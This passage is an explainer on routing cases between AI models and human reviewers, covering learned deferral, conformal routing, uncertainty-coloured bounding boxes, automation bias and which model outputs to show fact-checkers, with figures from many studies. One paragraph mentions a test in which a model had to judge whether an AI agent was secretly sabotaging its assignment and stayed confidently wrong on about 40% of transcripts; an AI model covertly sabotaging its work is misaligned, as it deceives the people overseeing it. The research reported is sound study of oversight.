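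**Learning to defer** means training a model on past cases to predict when a person should decide. Many versions add "defer" to the list of classes the model can choose. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) give a typical training penalty:

L = −log p(true class) − β log p(defer)

Here p is the model's output for each option, the outputs add up to 1, and β sets how strongly training favours deferral. Let q be the actual chance of each class, given the image. The average penalty is lowest when the model outputs q/(1 + β) for each class and β/(1 + β) for "defer". The model therefore just applies a confidence threshold, deferring when the most likely class has a chance below β.

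To account for the reviewer, the deferral term should count only in training cases that the reviewer got right. With a weight of 1 on those cases, β becomes h, the reviewer's chance of being right on a case like this one. The model then defers when h is greater than its own best chance of being right.

Wundram and Baumgartner compared two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty scores on a set of 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. A good rule should make the model more accurate on the images it keeps as it defers more. The learned methods did this at first, but accuracy on the remaining images fell once one method deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. Small changes in the deferral weight also caused large changes in the number of images deferred. One method had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether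 or not it could classify them. When the researchers added noise to the images, it tended to defer the ones it had classified correctly.

Three of the five uncertainty scores worked as intended on the original images, but Monte Carlo dropout did worse the more it deferred. No person judged the deferred images, and both learned methods used a fixed weight instead of a reviewer's record of successes and failures. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution in training these systems, but it does not show how well they work when they learn from such a record.

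Learning from reviewers takes a lot of data. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025), the learned methods used 8,000 labels per reviewer on one image collection and 50,000 on another. The methods may also need retraining when reviewers change.

**Conformal routing** avoids this training by using conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a list of plausible answers. Suppose a designer takes 1,000 labelled objects that the detector was not trained on and finds that the true class scored at least 0.20 on 95% of them. For each new object, the system lists every class that scores at least 0.20. If the new objects come from the same mix as the labelled ones, the list will contain the true class about 95% of the time, averaged over all objects.

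If the list has only one class, the system accepts that class. If an object scores 0.50 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 for "cyclist", the system sends it to the reviewer with the best record of telling those two apart. A reviewer with 90% accuracy on this distinction and 85% overall would get the object ahead of one with 70% on this distinction and 95% overall.

Bary and colleagues needed only 840 labels per reviewer on one collection and 1,500 on the other. Their method was about as accurate as the learned ones on everyday photographs. On skin lesions it was more accurate than them with two of the three models tested, although the reviewers there were simulated. But the method never checks whether the chosen reviewer is better than the model. It also ignores past cases in which the reviewer's answer was not on the list, which can make a careless reviewer look good.

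### Why the expected difference should decide

A model is likely to be wrong where it is uncertain, but a person may be just as likely to be wrong on the same cases. Xu and colleagues examined the 122 test questions on which their model was least confident. The model was right on 37.7% of them and the majority vote of unaided people on 35.2%, so sending them all to people would have lowered accuracy. An oracle choosing between the two answers to each question would have reached 53.3%, so people could correct some of the model's errors, but low confidence did not show which ones.

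A router should therefore estimate the difference between the person's chance of being right, h, and the model's, m. A designer can estimate both by filling in the two-by-two table separately for groups such as distant pedestrians or half-hidden cars. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so

value of a review = harm of an error × (h − m)

Suppose a reviewer has time to check two of the following five boxes. A box is "right" if its class is correct and its IoU is high enough. Harm is in arbitrary units.

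| Box | Model right (m) | Person right (h) | Harm of an error | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car half hidden behind a van | 50% | 55% | 4 | 0.20 |
| Parked car behind a fence | 60% | 90% | 2 | 0.60 |
| Distant pedestrian | 70% | 90% | 10 | 2.00 |
| Tram cut off by the edge of the picture | 80% | 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Nearby cyclist | 95% | 98% | 10 | 0.30 |

Ranking the boxes by the model's uncertainty selects the two cars, for a total value of 0.80. Ranking them by difference in accuracy selects the fenced car and the pedestrian, for 2.60. Ranking them by value selects the pedestrian and the tram, for 2.75. The model is least certain about the half-hidden car, but that box has the lowest value because the person can barely see the car's edge either.

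If some reviews take longer than others, the designer should rank boxes by value per minute. Without a fixed budget, people should review every box whose value exceeds the cost of checking it. At a cost of 0.5 units per check, they would review the pedestrian, the tram and the fenced car.

Suppose there is a second reviewer, and each reviewer can check one box. The second reviewer is right on 80% of distant pedestrians and 93% of cut-off trams, and is no better than the first on the other boxes. Giving the pedestrian to the first reviewer and the tram to the second is worth 2.00 + 0.65 = 2.65. The reverse assignment is worth 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75. The first reviewer is better at both boxes, but the advantage is worth much more on the pedestrian. Bary and colleagues mention learned methods that include error costs and limits on each expert's workload in the same calculation.

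These rankings use estimates from pilot cases. Some groups with few cases will show a large human advantage by luck, and the rankings will tend to select them, so the actual gain will usually be smaller than predicted.

### Two broader tests with little or no gain

Xu and colleagues tested routing on a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and signs of deception by an AI assistant. They left one source out of the routing tests because the model answered 98.3% of its questions correctly, which left 1,586 questions. About 420 people from Prolific answered the questions without the model's help, with three to five answers per question. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its own confidence. The researchers averaged the ratings for its most common answer and calibrated the result.

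They used 40% of the questions to calibrate the scores and set thresholds, and tested the rules on the other 952. The best rules were right on 69.3% of these, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The 0.4-point gain is four questions, three from a set of factual search questions and one from a set of graduate-level science questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it cannot show that the gain is real.

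The model was far more accurate than people, so the rules kept its answer on at least 93% of questions. Its confidence also gave no useful signal on the deception tasks (AUROC about 0.50). In one of these tasks, judging whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its assignment, the model was wrong on about 40% of the transcripts but remained highly confident. In another, people were slightly more accurate than the model, but routing with their unaided answers produced no gain because the confidence score could not identify which cases to send to them.

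In the later study by Shi and colleagues, routing had more room to help, since people and the model were almost equally accurate and an oracle could have gained more than ten points. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. The confidence scores included the model's stated confidence and the consistency of five of its answers. For each combination, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Even so, the result averaged 0.3 points below people or the model alone, whichever was better.

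Calibration made the scores match average accuracy more closely across the pooled datasets, but it did not necessarily help them separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and only 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. Within individual datasets, calibrated confidence was still off by 14 to 18 percentage points on average. A score of 0.7 might mean 85% accuracy on one task and 55% on another, in which case no single threshold would suit both.

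More elaborate routers had mixed results. One router was a language model that read only the question and followed written rules about what people do well, based on the findings of Xu and colleagues. It did about one point worse than the AI alone, averaged over the eight datasets. It gained 4.6 points on one deception dataset but lost 6.9 on cultural knowledge, so those findings did not carry over reliably.

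Another router was trained on 794 questions to predict whether a person would do better than a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. It beat both people and the model on two of the eight datasets. On four others its accuracy was identical to people's, which suggests that it sent every question to a person. It had apparently learned which of the two was better on each kind of task but could not identify the individual questions where the other was better.

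### Why the results differed

The fact-checking pipeline had a score that separated easy sentences from hard ones. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the model was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept and 60.5% of those it passed to people. People were clearly better than the model on the hard ones, presumably because they could look for evidence it had missed or misread. In the other two studies, at least one of these two conditions was usually missing. The deception tasks lacked a useful score, and the least certain questions in the study by Xu and colleagues were about as hard for people as for the model.

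Routing is also easier when all the items involve the same kind of task, because a given score is more likely to mean the same thing from one item to the next. The factual search questions in the study by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. Routing raised accuracy on them from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of only three questions out of 180. The fact-checking pipeline also gained 1.6 points.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured the gain. Jain and colleagues tuned their threshold on the sentences they tested, while the other two teams fitted theirs on separate questions. The average over 260 combinations also includes weak scores that a designer would discard after a pilot. None of the studies varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Before buying review time, a designer can use a pilot sample to check whether the score finds the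 model's errors and whether people do better on the items it selects.

### When to automate, assist or delegate

Routing changes what people know about the cases they receive, and this can change how well they do. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method that takes this into account. They work with yes-or-no questions and an AI that gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x, so it is right 90% of the time at x = 0.9 and 80% at x = 0.2. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who have seen x. The designer should automate a case when

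max{x, 1 − x} > V(x)

and otherwise give it to a person. Once V is known, the designer can predict the accuracy of many arrangements without trying each one. This relies on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For instance, a displayed 0.7 must have the same effect when it is the AI's exact estimate as when it is the average of a group of cases at 0.5 and 0.9.

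To measure V, the researchers had 1,501 people each check 30 statements written from Wikipedia articles. The participants could search the web and earned a bonus for accuracy. They also saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement, which it gave without internet access. At x = 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. They beat the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

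Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
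| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The researchers recommend the first arrangement, but the second was statistically indistinguishable from it. Almost all the benefit therefore came from choosing which cases went to people, and showing them the AI's estimate added very little. Automation also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing the estimate mattered much more when people had to decide every case, as a law or an organisation's policy might require.

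The prediction was furthest off for people without AI help, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people. For the same reason, if a designer estimates reviewers' accuracy from all cases and then sends them only the cases on which the AI is uncertain, the estimate will be too high.

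In an August 2026 revision, the researchers recalculated the best arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, using the 2024 measurements of how people respond. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the share going to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. By the accounting rule, people's advantage over the model on the statements they received fell from about 5 points to about 3, so each extra right answer would take about 35 reviews instead of 20. Having people decide everything would lower accuracy from the model's 86.4% to 83.0%, even if they saw its estimates.

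### Errors that no score can route

A confidence score cannot help with errors on which the model is confident. In the fact-checking pipeline, the model made about 236 errors, and more than half of them (about 125) were on sentences that never went to a person. People made about 80 errors on the sentences they received, so the model's confident mistakes accounted for most of the roughly 205 errors that remained.

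Raising the threshold would catch some confident errors, but reviewers would have to check many more correct answers and would wrongly change some of them. They can find out where confident errors occur with less work by checking a random sample of accepted predictions. If 24 of 300 sampled predictions are wrong and most of the errors are vans labelled as trucks, the designer can send all predicted trucks to a person, whatever their score. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for signs of error in the model's internal activity. Shi and colleagues tried this with Qwen and found no consistent gain over the better source.

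Missed objects have no score, so the designer has to choose which images a reviewer should search for them. Searching images and checking boxes can compete for the reviewer's time. Suppose photographs of crowded streets contain an average of 0.5 missed objects each, and a reviewer finds half of them by searching each photograph for a minute. Searching then corrects 0.25 errors per minute. If checking a box takes 10 seconds and corrects one error in every 20 boxes, it corrects 0.30 errors per minute, so the reviewer should start with the boxes. The reviewer should switch to searching once checking the remaining boxes would correct fewer than 0.25 errors per minute. This assumes that the errors are equally harmful.

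In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated a similar division of work for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. Staff can catch errors by reviewing cases before payment, but they do not have time to review every case.

The simulation used 2024 records in which auditors had already identified the errors. It compared an AI system that flags specific discrepancies in a case file with a statistical model that ranks whole cases by their risk of error. The AI could flag a wage that a caseworker had copied wrongly from a payslip. It could not flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would show it. Such an omission leaves no flag for a person to review, just as an object that a detector misses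 has no box to review.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors they check. In an ordinary review, staff search one part of a case, such as earned income, for ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. In the combined method, they check all the flags first and then search cases without flags, starting with the riskiest.

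| Review method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Ordinary review in order of risk | 25 |
| AI flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases | 26 |

In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flagged cases while the error rate was still above 6%, and ordinary review of the unflagged cases then brought it down. The flags mainly saved money. In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods reached the target, ordinary review alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

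Part of this saving comes from the assumptions that a flag is quicker to check and more likely to lead to a correction than an ordinary search. What flags can achieve alone also depends on which errors are assumed to be detectable. With a narrower or broader set of detectable errors, 14 to 27 jurisdictions reached the target using flags alone, compared with 25 to 27 using the combined method. The costs exclude building the AI system, and nobody has yet shown that such a system would perform this well on real case files.

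The District of Columbia was the only jurisdiction that the combined method failed to bring below 6%. It needed to remove about 57% of its payment errors by value, and the method removed 55%. One reason is that staff checked only the flags in a flagged case, not the rest of the file. An image pipeline has the same problem if a reviewer corrects a doubtful box without looking for missed objects elsewhere in the image.

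## Pointing the reviewer to uncertain boxes

After routing, a reviewer who opens a street scene with a dozen boxes still has to decide where to look and how long to spend on each box. An interface can help by colouring each box according to its localization uncertainty, so the boxes the detector has probably misplaced stand out. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested this on the KITTI images they had relabelled.

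### Design of the KITTI experiment

The researchers recruited 120 people through Prolific and did not require experience in labelling images. Each earned £2.50 for about 20 minutes' work, plus up to £1.00 for accuracy. To qualify, participants had to raise the mean IoU of a practice image from 87.5% to at least 90% within two attempts.

Each participant then corrected the boxes in 15 images. The boxes came from a version of EfficientDet, a compact object detector, that also predicts a variance for each edge. The researchers had used the average uncertainty of each image's boxes to sort the images by how difficult they were for the detector, and each person received five easy, five medium and five difficult images.

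Half of the participants saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders in a single colour, on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). This second group was also instructed to pay particular attention to uncertain boxes while still checking all of them, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the colours and the instruction.

### Quality and speed

| | Mean IoU with the careful labels | Time per image |
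|---|---|---|
| Original KITTI labels | 84.7% | – |
| Detector | 86.9% | – |
| Reviewers without colours | 88.28% | 26.69 s |
| Reviewers with colours | 88.98% | 24.76 s |

Reviewers improved on the detector by about 1.4 percentage points without colours and 2.1 points with them. The 0.70-point difference is small for any single box. For a square box that has the right size but sits too far to one side, it is equivalent to reducing the offset from 6.2% of the box's width to 5.8%, or by 0.4 pixels on a box 100 pixels wide. The colours also saved 7.2% of the time, or about 32 minutes per 1,000 images.

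People usually have to slow down to be more accurate, so a gain in both speed and accuracy suggests that the colours changed where reviewers spent their time. The two groups reported similar mental effort.

The next table gives the gain at each level of difficulty, in standard deviations, with its p-value (the probability of a gain at least this large if the colours had no effect).

| Images | Gain in quality | p | Gain in speed | p |
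|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.14 | 0.227 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.064 |
| Difficult | 0.29 | 0.055 | 0.39 | 0.018 |

On easy images, most boxes already fitted well, so the colours added little. The gain in quality was largest on medium images, so Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits grow with difficulty holds only for speed. On difficult images, more of the borders are presumably reddish, which makes the colours less help in choosing which boxes to correct, and some edges are too well hidden for either the model or people to place.

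### Which boxes reviewers edited

The researchers also analysed 10,574 individual boxes. They counted a box as edited if the reviewer's version and the detector's original had an IoU below 0.99. They modelled how the odds of an edit depended on the logarithm of the box's uncertainty. The coefficient was −0.45 without colours and +0.286 with them. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling of uncertainty lowered the odds of an edit by 27% without colours and raised them by 22% with colours.

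Reviewers without colours therefore spent more of their effort on boxes the detector had already placed well. Uncertain boxes tend to contain small or partly hidden objects, and reviewers may have worked on large, clear objects because they could see the edges. The 1% rule cannot explain the pattern, since moving an edge by one pixel changes the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one.

The difference between the groups at a given uncertainty u is

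log(odds with colours / odds without) = −0.858 + 0.736 × log u

At u = 1, near the certain end of the scale, the odds that people edited a box were 0.42 times as high with colours as without them. The ratio rose to 0.71 at u = 2, 1.18 at u = 4 and 1.96 at u = 8, so the colours moved editing effort from certain boxes to uncertain ones. This analysis doesn't measure whether the edits improved the boxes. The evidence of improvement comes from the image-level scores.

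### How firm the results are

The main tests were one-tailed, so only a difference in the predicted direction counted as evidence, which halves the p-value. The one-tailed p-values were 0.015 for quality and 0.045 for time. In two-tailed analyses that allowed for differences between participants, the p-values were 0.030 and 0.086. The evidence that colours save time across all images is therefore weak, but on medium and difficult images alone the saving was 2.4 seconds per image, with a two-tailed p of 0.042. The p-values in the table by difficulty are also one-tailed, and only the gain in quality on medium images would remain significant after doubling them and applying a strict correction for six comparisons.

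The quality result also depends on how good the initial boxes were. When the researchers controlled for this, the estimated gain over all images fell from 0.70 to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.136). The estimate fell while its margin of error narrowed, which suggests that the group with colours happened to receive images with somewhat better boxes. The researchers instead attribute the change to easy images, where colours help little. On medium and difficult images, the gain fell from 0.87 to 0.55 points and remained significant (p = 0.040). The lower figures are probably the better guide to what a pipeline would gain.

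Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues describe the result as complementarity. Reviewers clearly did better than the detector, with or without colours. It is less certain that they also did better than they would have alone, because none of them drew boxes on a bare image. The human baseline of 84.7% comes from KITTI's original annotators, who worked years earlier under different instructions. People told to fit every box as tightly as possible, and paid for accuracy, might have scored higher. A third group drawing boxes from scratch would have settled this.

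The score also left out objects that the detector missed, because it averaged the IoU only over objects that the detector had already boxed. Participants could not add boxes. The analysis of edits covers about six boxes per image, while the careful labels contain almost ten objects per image, so a large share of the objects probably had no box to correct. In a pipeline where reviewers can add boxes, colours might draw their attention away from objects without boxes.

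### The cost of marking a box as certain

A blue border marks a box as probably fine. Checking such boxes less often is a sensible use of time if the uncertainty is well calibrated, but otherwise the reviewer will miss errors they would have caught without the colours. Suppose reviewers without colours correct 40% of the misplaced boxes at the certain end of the scale. An odds ratio of 0.42 would reduce that to 22%. If 3% of 1,000 blue boxes are misplaced, reviewers with colours would correct about 5 fewer of them, which the extra attention to red boxes could easily offset. If unfamiliar scenes then raise the share of misplaced blue boxes to 10%, reviewers would correct about 18 fewer.

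Doctors reacted in a similar way to maps of uncertainty. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, asked four oncologists to correct a model's outlines of the prostate and rectum in scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with a colour map showing how much ten versions of the model disagreed at each point. Three of the oncologists worked 14% to 33% faster with the map, while the fourth only estimated the time.

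The main change with the maps was that the oncologists edited 50% fewer points in the most certain regions of the prostate, although the researchers had expected the maps to focus attention on uncertain regions. There was no clear trend for the rectum. The initial outlines were good, so leaving them alone may have been right, but the study had no independent standard for checking this. The oncologists always worked without the maps first, so practice may explain part of the time saved. One oncologist warned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to make necessary edits outside the coloured areas.

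The harm is clearest when the model misses something, because the absence of a mark can also reassure the reviewer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with an AI system that marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the system failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at fewer points per second in these cases.

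Readers may have been more reluctant to call women back at the second reading, which could explain part of the fall, since they also raised fewer false alarms on healthy cases that the system had wrongly marked. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and the system missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test. The result therefore shows what happens when a mark is missing, but not how often missing marks would harm patients in practice.

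Eye-tracking studies conflict on whether marks narrow a reviewer's search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found that 12 radiologists with AI marks looked longer at lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and covered less of the breast with their gaze (9.5% instead of 11.1%). They also got better overall at separating cancers from healthy cases. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found that three radiologists reading chest X-rays with boxes reached the lesions 1.3 seconds sooner but then read for 4.9 seconds longer and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. These results are for lesions with a correct box, and the radiologists always read the images with boxes before those without.

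The three radiologists differed sharply on 12 lesions in images that had no boxes, correct or false. One radiologist found 8 of them when reading without boxes, but only 2 in the session where other images had boxes. The other two found slightly more in the session with boxes. The first radiologist was by far the fastest and agreed with the display in 95% of all cases. Averaging results across reviewers can therefore hide the fact that one of them has largely stopped searching.

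### Ways to limit the cost

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues recommend checking the calibration carefully, sometimes requiring reviewers to inspect boxes the detector is certain about, and tracking how often reviewers correct those boxes. Checking calibration matters most just after training begins, when the detector has seen few labels and its colours may mislead reviewers. *MUHA* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), their published code and data, includes an interface that also dims the boxes the detector is certain about. They did not report a test of this interface, and it would probably make reviewers check those boxes even less.

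Telling people how accurate the marks are does not seem to be enough. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) had more than 600 people without medical training search mammograms for cancer, which was present in 6% of the images. Six of the seven groups saw red boxes that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and three of these groups learned the figure in advance. Knowing the figure did not reduce missed cancers, and it increased false alarms at the 33% and 67% levels.

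Changing when the marks appear may help more. In similar experiments, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks. However, they missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start. A box-review interface could ask the reviewer to search the bare image for missed objects before showing the coloured boxes.

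Another option is to mark every place worth checking, whether or not the model scores it as suspicious. In *Errors in visual search*, people looked for a letter T among Ls, and a cue that highlighted the position of every letter reduced misses of faint targets. Such a cue gives no false reassurance about particular items, though it slowed people down in earlier work by the same group. It also requires the locations of all the candidates, and a detector gives no locations for the objects it misses.

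### Highlights in text and code

Studies of text show more mixed benefits. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, and others saw likely errors highlighted. The highlights came from a trained error detector, from the translation model's own uncertainty, or from places that at least two of three other translators had changed. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of those who saw highlights were slower on biomedical texts than in their own later work without highlights, possibly because they stopped to check highlighted terms. The same share were faster with highlights on social media posts.

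The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them. Yet most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Even the highlights based on other translators' edits did not seem useful to them, which suggests that more accurate highlights alone would not convince reviewers that highlights help.

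Sarti and colleagues also tested whether highlights mark errors or merely prompt edits, by comparing the highlights with the edits of translators who had not seen them. In the Dutch texts, passages highlighted on the basis of other translators' edits were 4.3 times as likely to be edited as the rest when the highlights were visible, but only 2.6 times as likely when they were not, so some of the edits were a response to the highlight itself. In the Italian texts, the ratio was higher without visible highlights (6.0 against 4.6), so the highlights marked passages that translators tended to change anyway.

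In the same comparison on KITTI, reviewers without colours edited the uncertain boxes less often than the certain ones. The colours directed people to boxes they would mostly have left unedited. A designer therefore has to check the additional edits against careful labels to make sure they are improvements.

Highlights can also mark what people are likely to change instead of what the model is unsure about. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared the two with 30 programmers who used an AI system to complete code. They edited more of the highlighted code, and found the highlights more useful, when the highlights came from a separate model that predicted where programmers would make edits. For boxes, a model trained on the edits of the KITTI reviewers who worked without colours would learn to highlight the large, clear objects they preferred to adjust, so it would need to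 learn from thoroughly checked images instead.

Poor uncertainty estimates can make highlights useless or harmful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The other three saw a number for the whole answer, a number for each reasoning step, or red shading behind each uncertain word. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

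People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often (73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%), and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. Those who saw a figure for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. The researchers used common methods of estimating uncertainty without testing how well the estimates tracked errors, and they note that language models are often overconfident. More detail can thus make people feel that someone has already done the checking. The same could happen if each edge of a box had its own colour, which Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues propose as a next step. The colours would show the reviewer which side to inspect, but could also lead the reviewer to assume that the other sides are correct.

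### Combining colours with the choice of images

Colours guide attention within an image, so they can be combined with methods that choose which images people see. In active learning, a team repeatedly selects the unlabelled images likely to improve the detector most, has people label them, and retrains the detector. Localization uncertainty can be used both to select images and to colour the boxes, without an additional model. A team can also skip easy images, where colours made little difference, and send reviewers only medium and difficult ones. At 2.4 seconds saved per image, reviewing 10,000 such images would take about 6.6 hours less.

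Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues expect the benefits to compound, since better labels should produce a better detector, whose uncertainty estimates then guide reviewers more precisely. They have not tested this by retraining a detector on the corrected boxes. They also note that selection fills the reviewers' queue with unusual images, where calibration is weakest.

Using the same score to select images and colour boxes creates two further problems. First, if nearly every box in the selected images is red, the colours no longer help reviewers to choose among them. A team could rescale the colours to the range found in those images, but reviewers would need to know that blue then means only "less uncertain than the rest". Second, a misplaced box with low uncertainty makes its image less likely to be selected, and if the image is selected anyway, the box appears in blue. Adding some randomly chosen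 images to the queue and showing them without colours would give reviewers a chance to find such boxes.

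## Deciding how much of the model's answer the reviewer sees

Coloured borders show a reviewer which boxes to check, but the reviewer also sees the model's boxes, and seeing a proposed answer can bias a person's judgement towards it. This matters most after routing, because a good router sends people the cases on which the model does worst. In the fact-checking pipeline of Jain and colleagues, the model was right on 87.7% of all sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 that went to people. Reviewers who trust the model as if its overall accuracy applied to these cases will accept too many wrong answers. The designer must therefore decide whether to show them the model's verdict, the material behind it, or neither.

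### Measuring over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The first definition includes some errors that people would have made without the advice. People who saw no advice were wrong 38.5% of the time on sentences that the fact-checking model got wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore measure over-reliance on a display by how much worse people do on the model's mistakes with it than without it.

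This requires separate results for the items the model got right and the items it got wrong. If m is the share it got right, then

change in average accuracy = m × (change where the model is right) + (1 − m) × (change where it is wrong)

Suppose the model is right on 90% of items, and a display raises people's accuracy by 5 points on those items and lowers it by 30 points on the rest. Average accuracy rises by 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points, so a test that reports only the average would make the display look like an improvement, even though people miss many more of the model's errors when they use it.

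### Ten displays for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. A second saw the model's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations the model picked out as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts. Every display included a warning that the material could be misleading.

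The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 routed sentences for three of the conditions. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

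Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong (accuracy rose 2.5 points). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped even more where the model was right, but raters then corrected far fewer of its errors. Of the roughly 111 sentences the model got wrong, a typical rater would correct 68 unaided, 71 with quotations, and 50 with the reasoning and verdict added.

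Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only a verdict, they were less accurate on cases the model got wrong than without help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The groups were small, so this doesn't show that a verdict alone avoids over-reliance.

The display with only search results and the one with the debate neither helped nor harmed, and raters may have ignored them. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display. All nine displays slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them the most.

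Quotations may work better than reasoning because they are easier to check. The software ensured that each came word for word from the web page, so a rater only had to judge whether it was relevant and trustworthy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on a model when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task themselves. Quotations can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, since the model may have found the right page and misread it.

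### Matching the display to the routing rule

The best display depends on how often the model is right on the items people receive. If the rates in the table stayed fixed, people's accuracy would be

with quotations: 64.0 + 15.3m

with reasoning and verdict as well: 45 + 41m

Showing the verdict would be the best choice only when m is between 0.74 and 0.76. Below 0.74, people are more accurate when they see the evidence without the verdict. Above 0.76, the model alone is more accurate than people with either display, so people should not receive the items at all. The rates would not stay exactly fixed, because people also do better on easier items, but a designer can repeat the calculation with figures from a pilot.

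To measure the effect on the whole pipeline, Jain and colleagues tested the quotation display again with 264 people, so that each sentence had enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, up from 71.3% in the earlier vote without help. This raised the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Part of that gain may come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the new run. The gain also depends on voting among several raters. Individual raters in this run were right 75.1% of the time, so with one reviewer per sentence the system would reach about 87.7 + 0.146 × (75.1 − 60.5) = 89.8%.

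### What practice changes

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters after they had gained experience, some of it on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 routed sentences, up from 67.3%. That last improvement is slightly larger than what the less experienced raters had gained from quotations, although some of it may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

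Showing quotations no longer produced a significant gain. Showing the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

| Whole system, practised raters voting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

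Practised raters can probably find the evidence themselves, so they gain little from the model's searches but can still be misled by a wrong verdict. A pilot with newcomers may therefore favour a display that doesn't help the same people a few months later, or even makes them less accurate. All four systems still beat the model alone, because even raters with the full display were more accurate than the model on the sentences they received.

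### Offering two answers

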